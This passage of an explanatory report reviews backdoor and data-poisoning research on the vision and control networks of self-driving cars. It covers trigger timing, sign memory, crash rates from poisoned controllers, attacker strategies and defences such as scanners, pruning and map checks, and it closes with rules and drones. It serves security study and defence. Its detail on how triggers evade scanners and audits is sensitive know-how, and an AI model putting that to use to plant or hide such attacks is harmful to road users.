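The car would still not be safe with that early start, as it would be doing about 42 km/h at the 20-metre mark. If the trigger then hid the sign in every frame, a tracker with Apollo's rule would drop the sign 0.2 seconds later, and the car might release the brakes at about 40 km/h. With the 40-frame rule, the car would have slowed to about 26 km/h before the tracker dropped the sign. The result depends more on how long the tracker keeps a sign it no longer detects than on when the trigger becomes visible.

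#### Stop signs in a simulator

Wang and colleagues measured how much these rules matter for adversarial patches. They filmed printed stop signs with the patches on them and recorded how often each detector missed the signs at different distances. They then removed the same share of detections in a driving simulator with a tracker, planner and controller. At 25 to 35 mph, none of the published attacks they tried made the car run a stop sign, although the most effective one hid the sign 71% of the time, averaged over distance.

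The attacks failed to hide the sign at the distance where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker never lost it before the car had to start braking.

The researchers then designed patches for the stretch of road between the point where the sign first comes into view and the last point where braking would help. The rate of stop-sign violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average, reaching 100% in several settings. With a patterned T-shirt designed in the same way, the car hit a pedestrian in 82% of runs, compared with 47% for the original pattern. The main results don't include a collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so it isn't clear how many of those collisions the pattern caused.

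A poisoner could use the same insight by including more pictures of the trigger at the distances that matter, but at those long distances a sticker is only a few pixels wide. The patches in this study covered much of the sign, and a backdoor trigger that large would lose much of its advantage in stealth.

### Commercial cars that remember signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), an early road test, reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign reader. Later tests on more cars were much less successful. Wang, Xie and colleagues, from the same group as the simulator study, borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular US brands for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024; NDSS 2025). They drove the cars at 5 mph past stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs with patches meant to hide the signs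 from the cars.

The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and the stand-in network used to compute the patch, with three runs of each. In 28 combinations, the attack had no effect. In the other two, which both involved the same car, the attack hid the stop sign from the car in all three runs.

This low success rate is weak evidence about how well backdoors would work. The attackers couldn't inspect the cars' own networks, so they had to compute their patches on stand-in networks and hope that the patches would also fool the cars. A backdoor is already inside the car's own network, so its trigger doesn't have to carry over from another network.

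The study's other finding does apply to backdoors. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. These cars had stored the sign's type and position and kept both until they passed the spot, however long that took.

To hide a sign from such a car, a trigger must work during every period long enough for the car to store the sign. To invent one, it needs to work in only one. If there are m such periods and the attack succeeds in each with probability x, independently, then

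chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ

chance of inventing a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

An attacker who succeeds 80% of the time in each of three periods hides a sign 51% of the time and invents one 99% of the time. The number of periods is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance over which the car can read the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign. A faster car has fewer chances to store the real sign, so the sign is easier to hide. When Wang and colleagues applied this measure to two published attacks with average success rates of 57% and 48%, the rates fell to 7% and 5%.

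A backdoor that makes the car read "stop" as "speed limit" only at close range is also less likely to work, because the car may already have stored the correct sign. It is unknown how these cars would handle a stored "stop" that conflicts with a later "speed limit" at the same spot. An attack that makes the car detect a false stop sign or a false lower speed limit does not have this problem.

One of the four cars showed no memory, so it lacked that protection. The effect of memory on the vehicle's behaviour is also uncertain, because the researchers judged success by the sign shown on the dashboard. Menon (2026) writes in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* that sign readers of this kind relay what they read to the driver. A wrong number on the dashboard can mislead a driver, but the car does not necessarily act on it.

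### Poisoned models that drive

Few experiments have let a poisoned model drive and measured what the vehicle did. Chen and colleagues did so in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They poisoned recorded driving data for agents that learn from rewards, using the movements of other vehicles as the trigger. For example, an agent would suddenly turn left or brake when two cars passed it at the same time.

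At a poisoning rate of 10%, the agent trained with the main learning method failed to reach its destination safely in 53% to 100% of triggered runs, depending on the manoeuvre, the road and the chosen action. Simple manoeuvres were more effective triggers than complicated ones. An unpoisoned agent in ordinary traffic failed in at most 23% of runs.

These results support the fourth premise more than the third. The simulator gave the agent the positions of nearby vehicles, so the agent did not have to find them in camera images. The driving network also produced the sudden turn directly, with no separate planner to reject it.

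*BadDreamer* (2026) comes closer to camera-based driving. It poisons a world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a video, so that the model erases a certain rider from the predicted scene. With the clean model, the driving system planned to move left to avoid the rider, but with the poisoned model it planned to go straight on. The attack was more reliable when the rider was visible in all four input frames than in only some. The study measured planned paths on recorded video, not collisions.

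Small errors in an object's position can also matter, even if the object doesn't vanish. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) used the CARLA simulator to test cars that share sensor data. An attacker's car sent false data that made a stopped vehicle appear up to half a metre from its true position, outside the victim's lane. In 4 of 10 cases the victim braked late, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. In the worst case it was still moving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left before a collision.

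No model was poisoned in that test, but the error passed through the car's complete chain of perception, tracking, prediction and cruise control. A backdoor that shifts or shrinks a vehicle's bounding box, like those tested on lidar and fusion models, could cause the same kind of mistake. It would not always delay braking, as the six cases without a delay show.

#### Poisoned driving data and the brake pedal

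Burbano and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that poisoned data can make vehicles collide, but their attack does not involve a vision network. It targets the controllers that turn a plan into braking and steering. These are classical formulas with a handful of parameters, which engineers can tune from recorded driving. In one common type, called PID, the command at step k is

uₖ = K₁eₖ + K₂ Σ eᵢT + K₃(eₖ − eₖ₋₁)/T

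where e is the error, such as the difference between the actual and desired gap to the car ahead, and T is the time between steps. The attackers altered the recorded data slightly so that tuning would produce values of K₁, K₂ and K₃ that amplify one particular rhythm. The controller works normally until the car ahead speeds up and slows down in that rhythm. The victim then reacts too strongly and too late, and the gap swings more widely with each cycle.

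In a test in the CARLA simulator, a normal car drove between the attacker and the victim. The normal car copied the attacker's acceleration and braking, and the victim ran into the normal car while the attacker drove on. With gentle manoeuvres, the victim crashed in 33% of runs with a PID controller and 78% with another common type, LQR. With harder acceleration and braking, it crashed in every run with both controllers. Without the backdoor, the same manoeuvres never caused a crash.

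In a second test, patches on the road made the lane position seem to swing from side to side. The poisoned cars crossed the lane line by 43% or 62% of their width, while a clean car only touched it. The researchers repeated the car-following attack with small laboratory robots moving at 1 metre per second. The robots collided in 50% of runs when the leader's speed changed slightly and in all runs when it changed more. They never collided without the backdoor.

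Unlike most of the lane and obstacle studies, this study ran the same trigger against clean and poisoned versions, so the poisoning clearly caused the crashes. A search tool designed to look for dangerous manoeuvres found only one crash in 60 runs, which suggests that ordinary testing could miss the flaw. However, Burbano and colleagues acknowledge that the cars they attacked had no evasive system. In their worked example, the simulated car hit the one ahead at a relative speed of about 19 km/h, and an independent emergency brake might have prevented the crash. Their results don't show whether a poisoned image would have the same effect.

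### Drivers, backup systems and other traffic

A driver has little time to correct a late error. If a driver typically takes 2.5 seconds to react, then at 50 km/h a trigger that takes effect 20 metres from a stop sign leaves too little time to respond, unless the driver was already watching the sign with a foot near the brake. In a driverless taxi, only another system can correct the error.

Running a stop sign does not cause a crash unless someone is in the way. The car's cameras, lidar and radar may still detect cross-traffic, because the trigger affected only how the car read the sign. For a crash to happen, the car would have to misread the sign while another vehicle was crossing and also fail to brake for that vehicle. Failing to detect a pedestrian or misplacing a lane line is more directly dangerous, because the error concerns what the car would hit or the path it would follow.

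Whether false braking causes a crash also depends on the surrounding traffic. If two cars brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision only if the time gap between them was longer than its driver's reaction time. A backup system is unlikely to block the braking, because a sudden stop looks safe.

The fifth premise has the least support. None of the poisoning experiments above tested a poisoned vision model in a full-sized car with a map, a separate emergency brake and a driver ready to intervene. The map, the brake or the driver might prevent a crash, and no experiment shows how often they would.

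### One chosen car or every passing car

The first two premises need to hold only once for a whole fleet, but the other three must all hold during the same encounter with the trigger for a car to crash. A trigger left in place, such as a sticker or a patch of mud, therefore has many chances to cause a crash.

Suppose 5,000 cars pass a junction each day, 1% of them have the poisoned network, and a misread sign leads to a crash one time in 1,000. Fifty affected cars pass each day, or 700 in two weeks, which gives about a 50% chance of at least one crash. An attacker who can wait could therefore cause a crash even if the attack rarely works on any one car. However, the attacker cannot choose the victim, and the 700 passes produce up to 700 misread signs that a driver could report or the company could find in its records.

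An attacker who switches on a trigger for one car gets perhaps one attempt. With the same odds, that attempt would cause a crash 0.1% of the time, so the trigger has to be far more reliable. The advantage is that nobody else sees the error. Laser spots and ultraviolet light work this way, as do the driving manoeuvres studied by Chen and colleagues and by Burbano and colleagues. However, the attacker must be present, and a manoeuvre affects any poisoned car that is close enough.

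Trigger manoeuvres also resemble normal traffic. When Chen and colleagues trained their agents only on the trigger, similar but harmless manoeuvres set off the backdoor too, and the agents failed in 78% to 100% of such runs. A single overtaking car could set off a backdoor meant for two. Test drivers would soon notice a car that swerved whenever another car overtook it. After the researchers added similar manoeuvres with the correct response to the training data, the failure rate fell to between 0% and 13%.

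An attacker who drives near the target can also adjust the attack along the way. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a lead car and changed the adversarial pattern according to how the victim responded. In CARLA, they diverted the victim to a destination of their choice on 34 of 39 routes, while it otherwise drove normally. The attack needed no poisoned data, so poisoning the training set may be unnecessary for someone who wants to control one particular car and can drive in front of it.

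### The record of real incidents

None of the studies cited here documents a case of someone deliberately poisoning the training data of a vehicle in public use. They are experiments, not accident investigations, so this is weak evidence that it has never happened. A crash caused by a backdoor might also look like an ordinary recognition failure. To identify the cause, investigators would have to suspect a trigger, find it at the scene and trace it to the training data. By then, someone might have removed the sticker or switched off the light that acted as the trigger.

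The closest confirmed case is the accidental backdoor that Huang and colleagues found in OpenCLIP, a model that was not being used in a car.

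## Defences and rules

Most published defences examine a finished network, because researchers usually assume that the defender received the model from someone else and can't see its training data. TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence agency IARPA ran from 2020, worked on the same assumption. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues explain in its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the programme largely left out the search for poisoned examples. A car company that trains its own networks, however, can inspect the data before training, the network before release and the output on the road.

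### Records and label audits

A provenance record shows where each training picture came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. To make tampering detectable, software computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes. The supplier signs this hash with a cryptographic key. Before training, the developer computes the hash again and checks that it matches the signed one.

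Hashes protect against someone who buys an expired web domain and replaces the images on it, provided that the dataset's curators published them along with the links. They do nothing against a dishonest annotator, who signs the false labels along with the true ones. But once somebody finds a poisoned picture, the record shows who labelled it, and the company can remove that person's other work before retraining the network.

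Random rechecks find very few poisoned pictures. Training a second network on data from another source is more efficient, because people then review only the pictures where its output differs from the label. A set of a million pictures might again contain 5,000 accidental labelling errors and 250 wrongly labelled poisoned pictures. If the second network's output differs from 95% of the wrong labels and 2% of the correct ones, people have to review about 25,000 pictures, including about 238 of the 250 poisoned ones. The remaining 12 would probably be too few for a backdoor in a dataset of that size, although 20 were enough for the traffic-cone attack on a much smaller one.

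This kind of audit needs no classes, so it should also suit lane data. If an attacker moves a line by 60 pixels, the error is three times the 20 pixels that the standard benchmark tolerates. The audit might also catch pictures that turn into a different road when software shrinks them, because the second network would receive the shrunken version. It would miss the faint wave on pictures of 50 km/h signs, since those labels are correct. It also fails if the same attacker has poisoned the second network's data.

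A developer could instead look for signs of editing in the pictures. Liao and colleagues knew of no backdoor detector made for lane data, so they tried three general tools for spotting generated or manipulated images. On the CULane and TuSimple datasets, the most successful tool flagged 59% and 36% of the pictures with BadLANE's pasted mud. It flagged only 2.7% and 0.2% of the pictures from DBALD, which uses an image generator to paint triggers into the scene. All three tools were right about more than 90% of clean pictures, but that still allows a false-alarm rate of several per cent, so the tool may have flagged DBALD's pictures no more often than clean ones.

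When asked to look for visual anomalies in 100 poisoned pictures, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL found 6% of the cones and 3% of the mud. This is unsurprising, because cones are normal on roads. It is suspicious that the lane label moves whenever the cone is there, but nobody can see that pattern in a single picture.

### Clusters inside the network

Another way to find poisoned examples is to train the network first and then examine how it processes its training data. In the invented example, the "speed limit" class contains 1,000 genuine speed-limit signs and ten mislabelled stop signs. The network recognises the genuine signs by their numbers and the stop signs by their sticker, so its neurons activate differently for the two groups even though it gives both the same label.

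The developer records the activations in one of the last layers for every picture in a class and looks for a small, separate cluster. A variant gives each picture x a score:

score(x) = ((h(x) − h̄) · v)²

Here h(x) is the list of activations for the picture, h̄ is the average for its class, and v is the direction in which the activations in that class vary most. The developer removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains again.

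The method assumes that the poison is the main source of variation within the class. If night and day pictures differ more than stickered and plain signs do, v separates night from day, and the ten stop signs don't stand out. Clean-label poisoning is also harder to find, because a striped 50 km/h sign still has the features of a 50 km/h sign.

Lane data has no classes within which to compare pictures. A developer could cluster the whole dataset, but the pictures would naturally group by kind of road, such as motorways, tunnels and wet streets, so a group with mud on the road would look like one more kind.

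Networks often learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, so *Anti-Backdoor Learning* sets aside the examples whose loss falls fastest and later trains the network to forget them. This test doesn't depend on classes, so a developer could track the loss on lane pictures in the same way. However, the method would set aside the wrong pictures when clean ones are easy to learn, such as those of an empty, straight motorway, or when the network learns the trigger more slowly than clean data, which *BackdoorBench* found can happen with simple patches.

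### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has only the finished network and some clean pictures can search for a trigger that would work on it. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, looks for the smallest patch that turns every picture into a chosen class t:

minimise over m and p: Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ|m|

The mask m determines which pixels to replace, p is the pattern that replaces them, and |m| is the size of the mask. The weight λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches. The defender repeats the search for every class and compares the sizes. Making a network read any sign as a speed limit normally requires repainting most of the sign, but in a backdoored network, a patch the size of a sticker is enough. If one class needs an unusually small patch, the network may therefore have a backdoor.

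The comparison assumes that the trigger is small and that most classes have no backdoor. A faint wave across the whole picture breaks the first assumption. The search improves its guess step by step, so it also needs the network to respond a little to a nearly correct trigger. Reese and colleagues describe an attack, GRASP, that weakens this response, and it evaded scanners that search this way.

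The search takes much longer for object detectors. The scanner has to find both the class the attacker wants to change and the class that should replace it, and COCO's 80 classes give 80 × 79 = 6,320 possible pairs. A detector also proposes many boxes per picture. In TrojAI's tenth round, a scanner had 10 minutes per model, but Neural Cleanse and other older scanners needed 50 hours on average.

#### ODSCAN

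ODSCAN, a scanner built for object detectors, shortens the search in three ways. It first picks the most suspicious pairs of classes using a few clean images. It then places trial triggers only on or near the object they are meant to affect, because a trigger usually affects boxes close to it. After a few steps, it drops most of the boxes and keeps those whose predictions are already shifting towards the wrong class. These shortcuts reduce the search time to a few hundred seconds.

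ODSCAN correctly classified 94% of 594 object detectors from two TrojAI rounds, about half of them backdoored, compared with 61% for six scanners adapted from image classification. Guessing would get about 50%, so the adapted scanners did only a little better than chance.

These results come from the scanner's own team, but TrojAI also ran each submission on models that the teams had not seen. It scored the submissions by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. ODSCAN scored 0.951 in the tenth round and 0.926 in the thirteenth, where the models were more varied and the runner-up scored far lower. This is the best independent evidence that anyone can find a backdoor in an object detector without knowing the trigger.

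Even with 94% accuracy, most of the models a scanner flags could be clean. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor and the scanner is wrong about 6% of both backdoored and clean models. Among 10,000 models, it flags 94 of the 100 backdoored ones and 594 clean ones, so only about one flagged model in seven has a backdoor. False alarms occur because a search can find patches that work more than 50% of the time even in clean detectors, while reconstructed versions of real triggers often work only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN separates the two kinds of patch partly by how confident the detector is in the false box.

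After a scanner finds a trigger, people need to recognise it to look for it in the training archive. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify triggers that software had reconstructed from a single image classifier, choosing from eight options. With FEUD, a method from TrojAI, 92% of them recognised a clownfish, but only 17% recognised a strawberry, barely better than chance. Triggers that changed the texture of the whole picture were also hard to recognise, with at most 27% correct.

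#### Attacks without a victim class

ODSCAN assumes that the attacker wants to turn one particular class into another. Several attacks do not fit this assumption. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists BadDet and BadDet+ among the attacks that train the backdoor to affect arbitrary classes. Attacks that flood or blind the whole detector do not involve a pair of classes, and their trigger can be anywhere in the picture.

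DistScan, a scanner for these attacks, doesn't look for the trigger. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, observe that an honest detector's candidate boxes, before software merges them, contain the classes in roughly the same proportions as the training data. In a backdoored detector, the proportions shift, even on clean pictures. DistScan measures the gap between the proportions B in the candidate boxes and R in the training labels:

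D = ½ KL(B‖M) + ½ KL(R‖M), where M = (B + R)/2

KL is a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another, and D is zero when B and R are equal. If D exceeds a limit, the scanner flags the model. The scanner needs only a small set of clean pictures and a count of the training labels, not access to the weights.

On 288 models based on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, DistScan was right 97% of the time on average, 27 percentage points better than the best applicable earlier method. Its accuracy in everyday use is probably lower. In the main test, Wang and colleagues chose the cutoff for each method that gave the highest accuracy on the same models, although they also describe a way to set it from clean models alone. They also kept only backdoored models whose mean average precision fell below 0.05 when the trigger was present. An attack that strong changes the network drastically.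 A dishonest annotator who deletes the labels of people under umbrellas in 1.5% of the pictures might not shift the proportions enough to notice, and the study did not test that kind of attack.

### No target class to search for

Neural Cleanse fails on lane detectors at its first step, which is to try every possible target. A sign classifier with 43 classes has 43 possible targets, so the search can cover them all. A lane detector has no fixed list of targets, because an attacker can shift a lane by any number of pixels to either side or rotate it by any angle.

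Trying offsets in steps of ten pixels would shorten the list of targets, but comparing patch sizes would still fail. The comparison works only if most targets need a large patch, so that the attacker's target stands out. If a backdoor moves the line by 60 pixels, its trigger also comes close to producing a shift of 50 or 70, so the patches for all three will probably be small. On gentle bends, "straighten the lane" is nearly the correct output, so even on a clean network a search could find a very small patch that produces it.

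ODSCAN's shortcuts don't help either, because a lane line has no victim class and no box around which to place the trial trigger, and DistScan has nothing to count. STRIP, a check that runs while the car is on the road, measures how uncertain a classifier is about its choice of class, but a lane detector outputs a row of points instead of a class. Zhang and colleagues note that most defences may not apply directly to lane detection, and tested only pruning and fine-tuning. TrojAI's rounds covered images, text, software agents and network traffic, among other things, but Reese and colleagues list none on lane detection.

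Two ways around the problem seem worth testing. An attack that makes all the lines disappear has a single target, the empty output, so a defender could search for the smallest patch that erases the lane. For the other attacks, a developer could guess at the trigger by using software to paste 200 common roadside objects into each of 50 clean pictures and record how far the lines move, which takes only 10,000 runs of the network. The traffic cones turned the predicted direction much further in poisoned networks than in clean ones, so the right guess would be obvious. However, the guess has to match the trigger, and one upright cone might do nothing if the trigger is an upright cone beside a fallen one.

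Another option is to train a classifier to tell backdoored networks from clean ones by statistics of their weights, as some TrojAI teams did. This works best on small models and with a set of reference networks, and it needs no target class. A car company knows its own network design and could train a few hundred lane detectors as references, half of them with backdoors it planted itself. Reese and colleagues caution that methods developed for one kind of AI often fail on another, so this may not work on lane detectors despite its success with image classifiers.

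### Pruning and retraining

Some defences try to remove a backdoor without finding it first. Gu and colleagues found that certain neurons became active only when the trigger was in the picture. A defender can therefore run clean pictures through the network, record the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and remove neurons starting with the least active. This pruning stops when accuracy on clean pictures starts to fall.

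Fine-tuning, which means training the network further on clean data, has little effect on neurons that are inactive on clean images, because changing their weights would not alter the loss. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) therefore prunes these neurons first, then fine-tunes the network to repair the damage to its accuracy on clean images.

The three researchers, two of whom had also worked on BadNets, tested the method on a version of the BadNets sign detector in which half of the training pictures were poisoned. The trigger made the detector misclassify signs, but not as any particular class. The researchers also built a second attack, designed to survive pruning. The attacker first removes the silent neurons, then trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and finally puts the silent neurons back as decoys.

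| Sign detector | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, no defence | 84.9% | 99.1% |
| Ordinary attack, fine-tuning only | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| Ordinary attack, pruning and fine-tuning | 87.3% | 28.8% |
| Attack with decoys, no defence | 82.0% | 89.9% |
| Attack with decoys, fine-tuning only | 87.2% | 41.9% |
| Attack with decoys, pruning and fine-tuning | 87.4% | 36.6% |

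Liu and colleagues define an attack's success rate as 1 − (accuracy with the trigger ÷ accuracy without it). After pruning and fine-tuning, the detector classified about 62% of triggered signs correctly, up from under 1%. The sticker also causes some errors in a clean network, for which Gu and colleagues' results give a success rate of 9%. Allowing for these errors, the defence removed about three quarters of the backdoor's effect. It did better against two attacks outside driving, cutting success from 100% to 0% in face recognition and from 77% to 2% in speech recognition.

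Fine-tuning alone worked much better against the attack with decoys than against the ordinary one. In the decoy attack, the backdoor shares neurons with normal sign reading, so training on clean pictures changes them. An attacker must control training to add the decoys, so someone who only supplies poisoned pictures cannot use this attack.

#### Lane detectors

The same two tools did poorly on lane detectors, at least in tests by the attacks' designers. Zhang and colleagues pruned neurons from a 512-neuron layer of a LaneATT network that contained their mud backdoor.

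| Neurons removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| 75 | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 79.3% | 83.9% |
| 125 | 30.1% | 62.4% |
| 200 | 0% | 7.0% |

At every pruning step after the first, the network had lost more of its clean accuracy than of its backdoor. Liao and colleagues found the same with DBALD. Removing 50 neurons barely changed the attack's success rate, from 74.19% to 73.67%. Removing 400 cut it to 15.87% but also cut clean accuracy from 74.20% to 21.19%. Even a trigger with hardly any effect scored 32% on the same dataset, so the pruned network was failing to find lanes with or without the trigger.

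One possible reason is that a lane detector needs the neurons that respond to mud. Brown patches and rough textures appear on many roads, and the network has to process them to find the markings. A yellow square on a stop sign, by contrast, resembles nothing else in the data, so a few otherwise inactive neurons can specialise in it. Neither study examined which neurons the trigger activated, so this is a guess.

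Fine-tuning weakened both backdoors more than the published success rates indicate. BadLANE's success rate fell by 3.45% after 25 passes through the clean data and by 7.41% after 50, to about 87%. DBALD's fell from 74.19% to 63.68% after 50 passes. But both rates include points that match even when the trigger does nothing. If we again treat 53% as zero for BadLANE and 32% as zero for DBALD, fine-tuning reduced the real effect from 88% to 72% for BadLANE, a drop of roughly a fifth, and from 62% to 47% for DBALD, a drop of roughly a quarter.

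BadLANE's success rate fell slightly more in the second 25 passes than in the first, so longer training might have weakened it further. Neither group reported using pruning and fine-tuning together, the combination that worked on the sign detector. Their results show that these backdoors resist a brief attempt at removal, but a determined developer might still remove them.

#### Object detectors

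Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean pictures, about 2% or 4% of the training data, and repeated each test with ten different selections of pictures. Most of the attacks that hide signs still succeeded more than 40% of the time. A variant of fine-tuning designed to find more stable solutions did not solve the problem either. The researchers were testing defences against their own attacks, and a car company would have far more than 100 clean pictures.

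Dunnett and colleagues knew of no removal method that works on object detectors of every design. They describe one earlier method limited to detectors like Faster R-CNN, which propose regions and then classify them. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, which appeared four months later, proposes a more general approach. It computes small changes to a picture that make the detector miss or mislabel an object, much as a trigger would, and then trains the detector to resist them. The defender doesn't need to know the real trigger, but the approach relies on the assumption that training against the computed changes also weakens the detector's response to that trigger.

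TrojAI added rounds on backdoor removal in its final year. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still unsolved, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. If a company still has its data and can identify the poisoned part, training a new network on the rest is safer than repairing the old one.

### Checks while the car is driving

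STRIP looks for a trigger in the camera picture itself. The software blends the picture with a series of unrelated ones and asks the network to classify each blend. For an ordinary stop sign, the answers vary, because the blending hides different parts of the sign. A strong trigger forces the same answer every time. STRIP measures this with the entropy of the class probabilities,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

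which is near zero when the network is sure of one class and high when it is undecided. If the average entropy over the blends is unusually low, the software rejects the picture.

Yuan and colleagues tested STRIP against their fluorescent heart. The attack success rate fell by only 2.9 points on average across two object detectors and two vision-language models. STRIP stopped the attack in two to four of the 104 photographs tested on each model. They explain that the heart is partly transparent and lies on the main part of the sign, not in a corner of the picture, so STRIP's blending may cover it and the model's answers may vary as they would for a clean sign. Compressing the pictures, another common defence, had no effect because it destroys fine pixel patterns but not a painted heart.

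They don't report how often STRIP rejected clean signs or how they chose the rejection limit. A stricter limit would have caught more triggers but also raised more false alarms. The explanation is still plausible, and it points to a real weakness in STRIP, which relies on the trigger surviving the blending better than the sign does.

Checks of this type also take time. If the detector needs 6 milliseconds per picture, 20 blends take 120 milliseconds. A camera delivers a new picture every 33 milliseconds, so the car could check only about one in four. Dunnett and colleagues describe a related method for detectors that keeps the object and changes the background. As the background changes, the detector's confidence varies for an ordinary object but stays steady for one with a trigger. This works only if the trigger is on the object, because a trigger elsewhere in the scene, such as a ball at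 the roadside, would disappear along with the background.

#### Maps and simple rules

A map check works without any information about the trigger. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera network reports a speed limit, the car can slow down until it has resolved the conflict. The check relies on a current map and an accurate estimate of the car's position. It can't confirm temporary signs at roadworks or the presence of pedestrians.

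Checking detected lanes against a map works only if the car knows its position accurately enough. In the earlier example, an offset of 60 pixels moved the lane by 0.6 metres at a point 10 metres ahead. A car that knows its sideways position to within 10 centimetres would notice this shift, but one with an error of 2 metres would not. The check is also worthless if the car works out its sideways position from the lane lines that the network has detected, because moving the lines also moves the car's estimate of its position, and the lines still appear to match the map. Similarly, a company that draws its maps with the same poisoned network may copy the false sign into the map.

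The software could also treat a detected lane as unreliable if it jumps half a metre sideways between two frames, since real lanes don't do this. This check would work best when the trigger comes into view suddenly, like a splash of mud on the road. Mud that was already on the lens when the car set off would cause no jump. Combining cameras with other sensors also helps protect against missed obstacles, but does little for signs and lanes. None of these checks needs a target class, so they suit lane detection better than most published defences, but the lane-poisoning studies did not test them.

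### What the rules ask for

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cyber security in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it. To get a new type of vehicle approved, a manufacturer must show that it has a system for managing cyber risks from development to the end of the vehicle's use. It must also assess the risks to that vehicle type, including those from suppliers, and test whether its protective measures work. An annex lists threats such as tampered software updates and manipulated vehicle data, but it doesn't mention training data. A manufacturer could treat a dishonest labelling firm as a supplier risk, and an authority could ask how the manufacturer had checked the labels, but the regulation doesn't require either of them to raise the subject.

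ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from December 2024, deals directly with AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set requirements for their datasets, check the data against them, and assemble evidence that the AI component is safe enough. It mainly covers errors such as missing situations or wrong labels, while a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cyber-security engineering. A thorough check under ISO/PAS 8800 might find dirty-label poisoning by accident, but good results on ordinary test images would not rule out a backdoor.

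The EU AI Act has the most explicit rule on data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". It also covers tampering with pre-trained components, which includes a backdoor in a downloaded network.

However, the article does not apply directly to cars, because Article 2 exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI under those laws. The duty to guard against data poisoning can therefore apply to a lane detector only through later vehicle legislation, and the wording "take into account" gives the Commission some freedom over how much of it to adopt.

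The United States does not apply Regulation 155, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. The most relevant US government document is voluntary guidance called *AI Data Security*, which the cyber-security agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI published in May 2025 with agencies from the UK, Australia and New Zealand. *AI Data Security* lists poisoned data as one of the main risks and discusses how attackers can buy expired domains to poison datasets. It recommends tracking where data came from, using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, and screening data for anomalies before training.

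The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, is also voluntary. It recommends that developers document the source of public training data, on the grounds that people will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. Such records help a company find out which models a known attack has affected, but they do not reveal unknown attacks.

| Rule or guidance | Binding for cars? | Names data poisoning? | Evidence it asks for | Would that expose a backdoor? |
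|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, where a country applies it | No | Risk assessment, supplier controls, security tests | Only if the manufacturer or authority chooses to include training data |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Not its main concern | Dataset checks and a safety argument | Possibly, if the labels are visibly wrong |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not directly | Yes | Measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning | Possibly, depending on the tests used |
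| *AI Data Security* | No | Yes | Records, signatures and anomaly checks, as recommendations | Tampering after signing, yes; a dishonest annotator, probably not |
| UK Code of Practice | No | Yes | Records of data sources, as a recommendation | No, but it helps to trace one |

None of these documents requires a scan of the finished network or sets a limit for an acceptable result. For object detectors, a regulator could ask for something like a TrojAI test, in which an outside body plants backdoors in copies of the manufacturer's network and counts how many the manufacturer's scanner finds. No scanner for lane detectors has yet passed such a test, so a regulator would have to rely on label audits by someone other than the original supplier and on trials with likely triggers.

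## Drones and industrial robots

The networks in drones and robot arms can learn backdoors just as those in cars can, because they learn from labelled examples with the same training objective. Drones and robot arms differ from cars in how the trigger reaches the camera, how much other training data accompanies the poisoned examples, and what happens after the network makes a mistake.

| | Self-driving car | Drone | Industrial robot arm |
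|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the trigger in the picture | Grows within seconds as the car approaches | Changes with height | Nearly constant, because the camera and workplace are fixed |
| Training pictures | Up to millions | Often a few thousand | Often a few hundred of each part |
| Sensors that could contradict the camera | Often lidar, radar and a map | Often only satellite positioning and a height sensor | Sometimes a depth camera or force sensor |
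| Safe response to doubt | Brake | Hover or climb while the battery lasts | Stop |
| Protection that doesn't use vision | Sometimes radar braking | Usually little | Often fences, light curtains and stop buttons |

### Landing pads and aerial photographs

When a drone's camera points straight down, the size of an object in the picture depends on the drone's height. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 10-centimetre sticker on a landing pad is 1 pixel wide from 100 metres, 10 pixels from 10 metres and 50 pixels from 2 metres. A drone descending at 1 metre per second takes 10 seconds to cover the last 10 metres. At 30 frames a second, its camera takes 300 pictures in that time, compared with 43 for the car approaching a stop sign. The trigger therefore has more chances to work during a landing, but it also has to work upside down, because a drone can approach from any side.

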